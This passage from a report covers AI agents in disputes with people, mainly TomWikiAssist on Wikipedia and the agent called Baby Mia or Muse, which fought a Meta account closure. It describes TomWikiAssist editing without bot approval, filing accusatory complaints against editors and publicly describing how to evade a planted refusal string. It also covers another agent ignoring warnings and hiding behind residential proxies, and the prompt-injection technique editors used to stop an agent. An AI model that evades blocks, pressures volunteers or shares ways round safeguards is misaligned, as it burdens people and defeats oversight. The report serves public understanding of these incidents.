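Onlookers were more divided. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh happened to see sided with the agent, though this was not a systematic count. He blames the "bullshit asymmetry principle" (checking a claim takes far more work than making one) rather than foolishness on the readers' part.

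One commenter on his blog argued that the maintainers could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code for its performance instead of for who wrote it. Another replied that a human beginner would at least have learned something from the feedback. Rejecting the code for its performance would also have required reviewing it first, and the maintainers reached their verdict only in later discussion. If every agent were entitled to a technical review, anyone running one could use up as much volunteer time as they liked.

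Amateur investigators tried to identify the operator. They may have succeeded, but nobody has confirmed a name, and a wrong guess would have exposed a stranger to the kind of public accusation Shambaugh had just faced.

GitHub is not known to have acted on its own initiative. The day after his first post, Shambaugh reported that the agent was still active on GitHub and that nobody had claimed it. The agent became inactive only around the time its operator came forward, which suggests that the operator switched it off.

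Shambaugh wanted the agent stopped, but he also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online. These goals can conflict because GitHub usually hides an account's posts when it suspends the account. It would have been better to freeze the account, keeping its existing pages visible but blocking new ones.

Ars Technica acted faster over the invented quotations in its article. That Friday, a staff member announced on its forum that the site had pulled the article and locked the comments, and that readers could expect an explanation after the weekend. Shambaugh links to a copy that survives in a web archive.

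### TomWikiAssist at Wikipedia

In the first week of March, TomWikiAssist, an agent running on Anthropic's language model Claude, wrote and edited Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting, including "Constitutional AI", "Scalable Oversight" and "Long Bets". Editors accepted some of its changes at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Around 6 March, a volunteer recognised the style as machine-written and left a standard warning on the account's talk page, where editors exchange messages.

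In *Being Flagged* (2026), a post on its blog, the agent called the warning reasonable and claimed to have checked its citations against academic databases. It had added a notice to its user page identifying itself as an AI, but admitted it should have done this at the start.

Wikipedia already prohibited people from using AI to write new articles from scratch, but the formal reason for the block was an older rule that bots need approval before they edit. The agent had never applied for approval. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later said it disliked how slow the approval process was. A rule like this is useful because an administrator can enforce it without finding an error in an article or knowing who operates the bot.

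The most detailed account of what followed is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. A few days after the block, Ilyas Lebleu, the administrator who had imposed it, asked the agent what it had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages, so the agent was able to answer at length, and it volunteered its operator's full name.

This created a problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity. It was unclear whether a person had broken the rule, or even whether the name was correct. An agent can name the wrong person, who would then have to explain that they were not involved.

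An editor then tried to disable the agent by planting text on its talk page. The agent replied with what amounted to a formal complaint. It alleged incivility because the editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and harassment because of the planted text. It also argued that asking who ran it was an attack on a private individual. Because the block prevented it from posting on the noticeboard where administrators handle such complaints, it asked any uninvolved editor to file the complaint there. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

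The complaint could have caused the editor more trouble than the blog did. Volunteers may have to defend themselves against even a silly accusation if it is made under their site's rules, and an agent can write such accusations all day.

The agent gave its version of events in *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), dated 12 March. The post is much milder than the attack on Shambaugh, calling the block "fair" and conceding that looking for a responsible human is "a reasonable thing to want". But it identifies two editors by username, accuses one of trying to manipulate the agent, and omits the complaint against that editor. The agent followed a rule to wait 48 hours before posting, according to Malwarebytes, but a delay doesn't achieve much unless somebody reads the draft in the meantime.

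### The operator of TomWikiAssist

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. 404 Media broke the story in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Jacobs told the site that Wikipedia lacked important material and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to identify who ran the agent, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He told Nieman Lab that the editors were "quite disoriented and terrified", in an interview quoted in Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

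By the agent's account, Jacobs set a general direction but did not choose the articles or review the edits before they went live. He was more involved later, and told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. Gizmodo concludes that the agent was performing at its owner's behest, but his statement does not establish that. Still, an operator who suggests a post about a dispute can expect it to criticise the other people involved.

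The editor whom the agent had accused searched the project's public history on GitHub and found that the operator had changed the code between two attempts to disable the agent. Jacobs may not have read the articles in advance, but somebody was evidently monitoring the agent by then.

Knowing the operator's name made less difference than people debating traceability might expect. Editors had already stopped the account without the name, and the blog posts stayed online after reporters published it. But the name gave reporters someone to question, which is how the public learned that the posts may have been his idea. Nobody has been able to question MJ Rathbun's operator in the same way.

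### Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline

When TomWikiAssist appeared, Wikipedia's editors had been discussing a stricter rule on AI-written articles since December 2025. A separate thread on protection against agents began in mid-February and drew more than 140 comments.

On 20 March the English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". The *Single-page Edition* (2026) of The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reproduces the text and its two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance.

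Sources describe the vote differently. ACS's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* cites 404 Media for a count of 40 to 2, and Beutler Ink gives the same count. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions a discussion among more than 40 editors. The Signpost gives no count but reports a "SNOW-like consensus", Wikipedia slang for a result too lopsided to need more debate. These accounts are compatible, since Wikipedia decides such questions by weighing arguments instead of counting votes, and 40 to 2 is probably a tally of the opinions expressed.

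Beutler Ink points out that TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the guideline, and the dates are consistent with that. But Lebleu, who formally proposed it to the community, was also worried about agents. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair, adding that an agent can cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person, even one using a language model.

The guideline covers only article text, so it would not have stopped the agent's complaint or its blog. It also depends on editors recognising AI-written text. David Lovett, a veteran editor whom Adair interviewed, wanted something stricter. In September 2026 the English Wikipedia switched on a warning that appears when someone pastes text containing traces of a chatbot into its visual editor. The warning may make a careless person reconsider, but an agent that submits edits directly to the site would bypass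 it.

On 19 March, the day before the guideline took effect, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had been making AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignoring warnings, and using residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home connections. The account stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. The Wikipedian considers the earlier case better in one respect, because TomWikiAssist at least admitted it was an agent.

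Some Wikipedia editors suspected that the TomWikiAssist account was a person playing a joke. Another editor argued that whether this was true made "no meaningful difference in how we proceed". For Wikipedia this is right, because an administrator only has to decide whether the account should keep editing. A court deciding a libel claim would need to know much more about who wrote what.

Wikipedia's blocks also come close to what Shambaugh wanted from GitHub. A blocked account can't edit, but anyone can normally still examine its past edits in the page histories.

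### Planting text to disable an agent

On TomWikiAssist's talk page, editors planted a string of characters that makes Claude models refuse to continue. If the agent reads a page containing the string, the model returns a refusal instead of the next command, and the agent stops. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider controls an agent by putting text where the agent will read it.

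The Wikipedian reports that the string worked the first time. The agent fell silent, but an editor blocked the account at around the same time, so the silence is weak evidence. The operator's change to the code is better evidence, because the operator would have had little reason to make it if the string had no effect. The second attempt failed. An operator who knows about such a string can remove it with a few lines of code before the page reaches the model.

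Planting the string also had side effects. Malwarebytes reports that the agent described the string on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and suggested ways around it. Other operators who read the post could then protect their own agents. The string gave TomWikiAssist something to complain about and let its operator present the editors as the aggressors.

The string could also have kept the editors from getting information. Lebleu was trying to find out what the agent was for, and if the second attempt had worked, it would have cut off the only participant answering questions.

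Planted text can also affect bystanders. The Wikipedian's writer used Claude to analyse the long talk pages in this dispute. A string planted on one of those pages could have interrupted that work, or disabled a Claude-based assistant reading the page aloud to a blind person. It would not have affected an agent running on another company's model.

Some onlookers would go further than making an agent refuse. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog suggested telling agents that a project couldn't merge their code until they sent bitcoin, emailed their owners for permission or turned themselves off. Emailing the owner is harmless and might have alerted the February operator sooner. Tricking an agent into sending money is theft, whatever the agent has done, and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions may damage other people's accounts.

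Sites that can block an agent's account have little reason to use planted text. It might be more defensible on a target's own website, where there is no account to block, but a determined operator could still get around it.

### When platforms close accounts

Large platforms rely much more on automated systems, which can stop the wrong agent. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) describes the case of Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina. For months he had used Muse, Meta's own AI agent, to run parts of the business, including posting AI-generated videos to its Facebook pages. In early November, Meta's moderation system disabled the pages.

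Thomas says Meta did this because it "detected my AI". In Koebler's slightly different account, Meta's security system flagged the agent as a suspected hacker. If Koebler is right, the system wrongly treated an agent that Thomas had authorised as an intruder, and Meta was not enforcing a ban on agents.

The pages were down for about a week, and Thomas says new enquiries stopped because he does all his marketing through Facebook. Meanwhile the agent contacted lawyers, regulators, the FBI and journalists, and sent a fax to the White House. It also set up a call with Senator Tim Scott's office. After the office got involved, a Meta employee contacted Thomas, and he soon got his pages back.

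On 16 November he sued Meta in a county court for $75,000, claiming at least $25,000 in lost work. He says the agent handled the whole case. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Baby Mia had not attacked anyone, and its owner was easy to find, yet it apparently took a senator's office to get a person at Meta to look at the problem. Someone reporting a real attack by an agent might have just as much trouble reaching a human. The agent's campaign also made more work for every office it contacted. Koebler received four of its emails and says such messages have been flooding in.

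In 2025, Reddit banned undisclosed AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers had run on r/changemyview, and threatened the researchers with legal action. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, then announced plans to use outside services to check whether users were human without learning their names. Such a check can make it harder for an agent to pose as a person, but an operator could pass it and then hand the account to an agent. The target of an attack also wouldn't learn from the check who was responsible.

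### How little has been recorded

On 14 November 2026, Matias (2026), who researches online harassment, asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common. The only example he linked to was the attack on Shambaugh nine months earlier.

The AI Incident Database records that attack and keeps a copy of one of Shambaugh's posts about it. But the database covers AI harms of every kind and depends largely on cases already reported publicly, so it can't show how often agents attack people.

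The known cases are unlikely to be typical. MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist both identified themselves as agents and kept public blogs, which made them easy to write about. Both also encountered experienced volunteers who recognised that they were dealing with an agent. If an agent attacked someone under an invented human name, the target would probably take it for ordinary abuse and report it as such, if at all.
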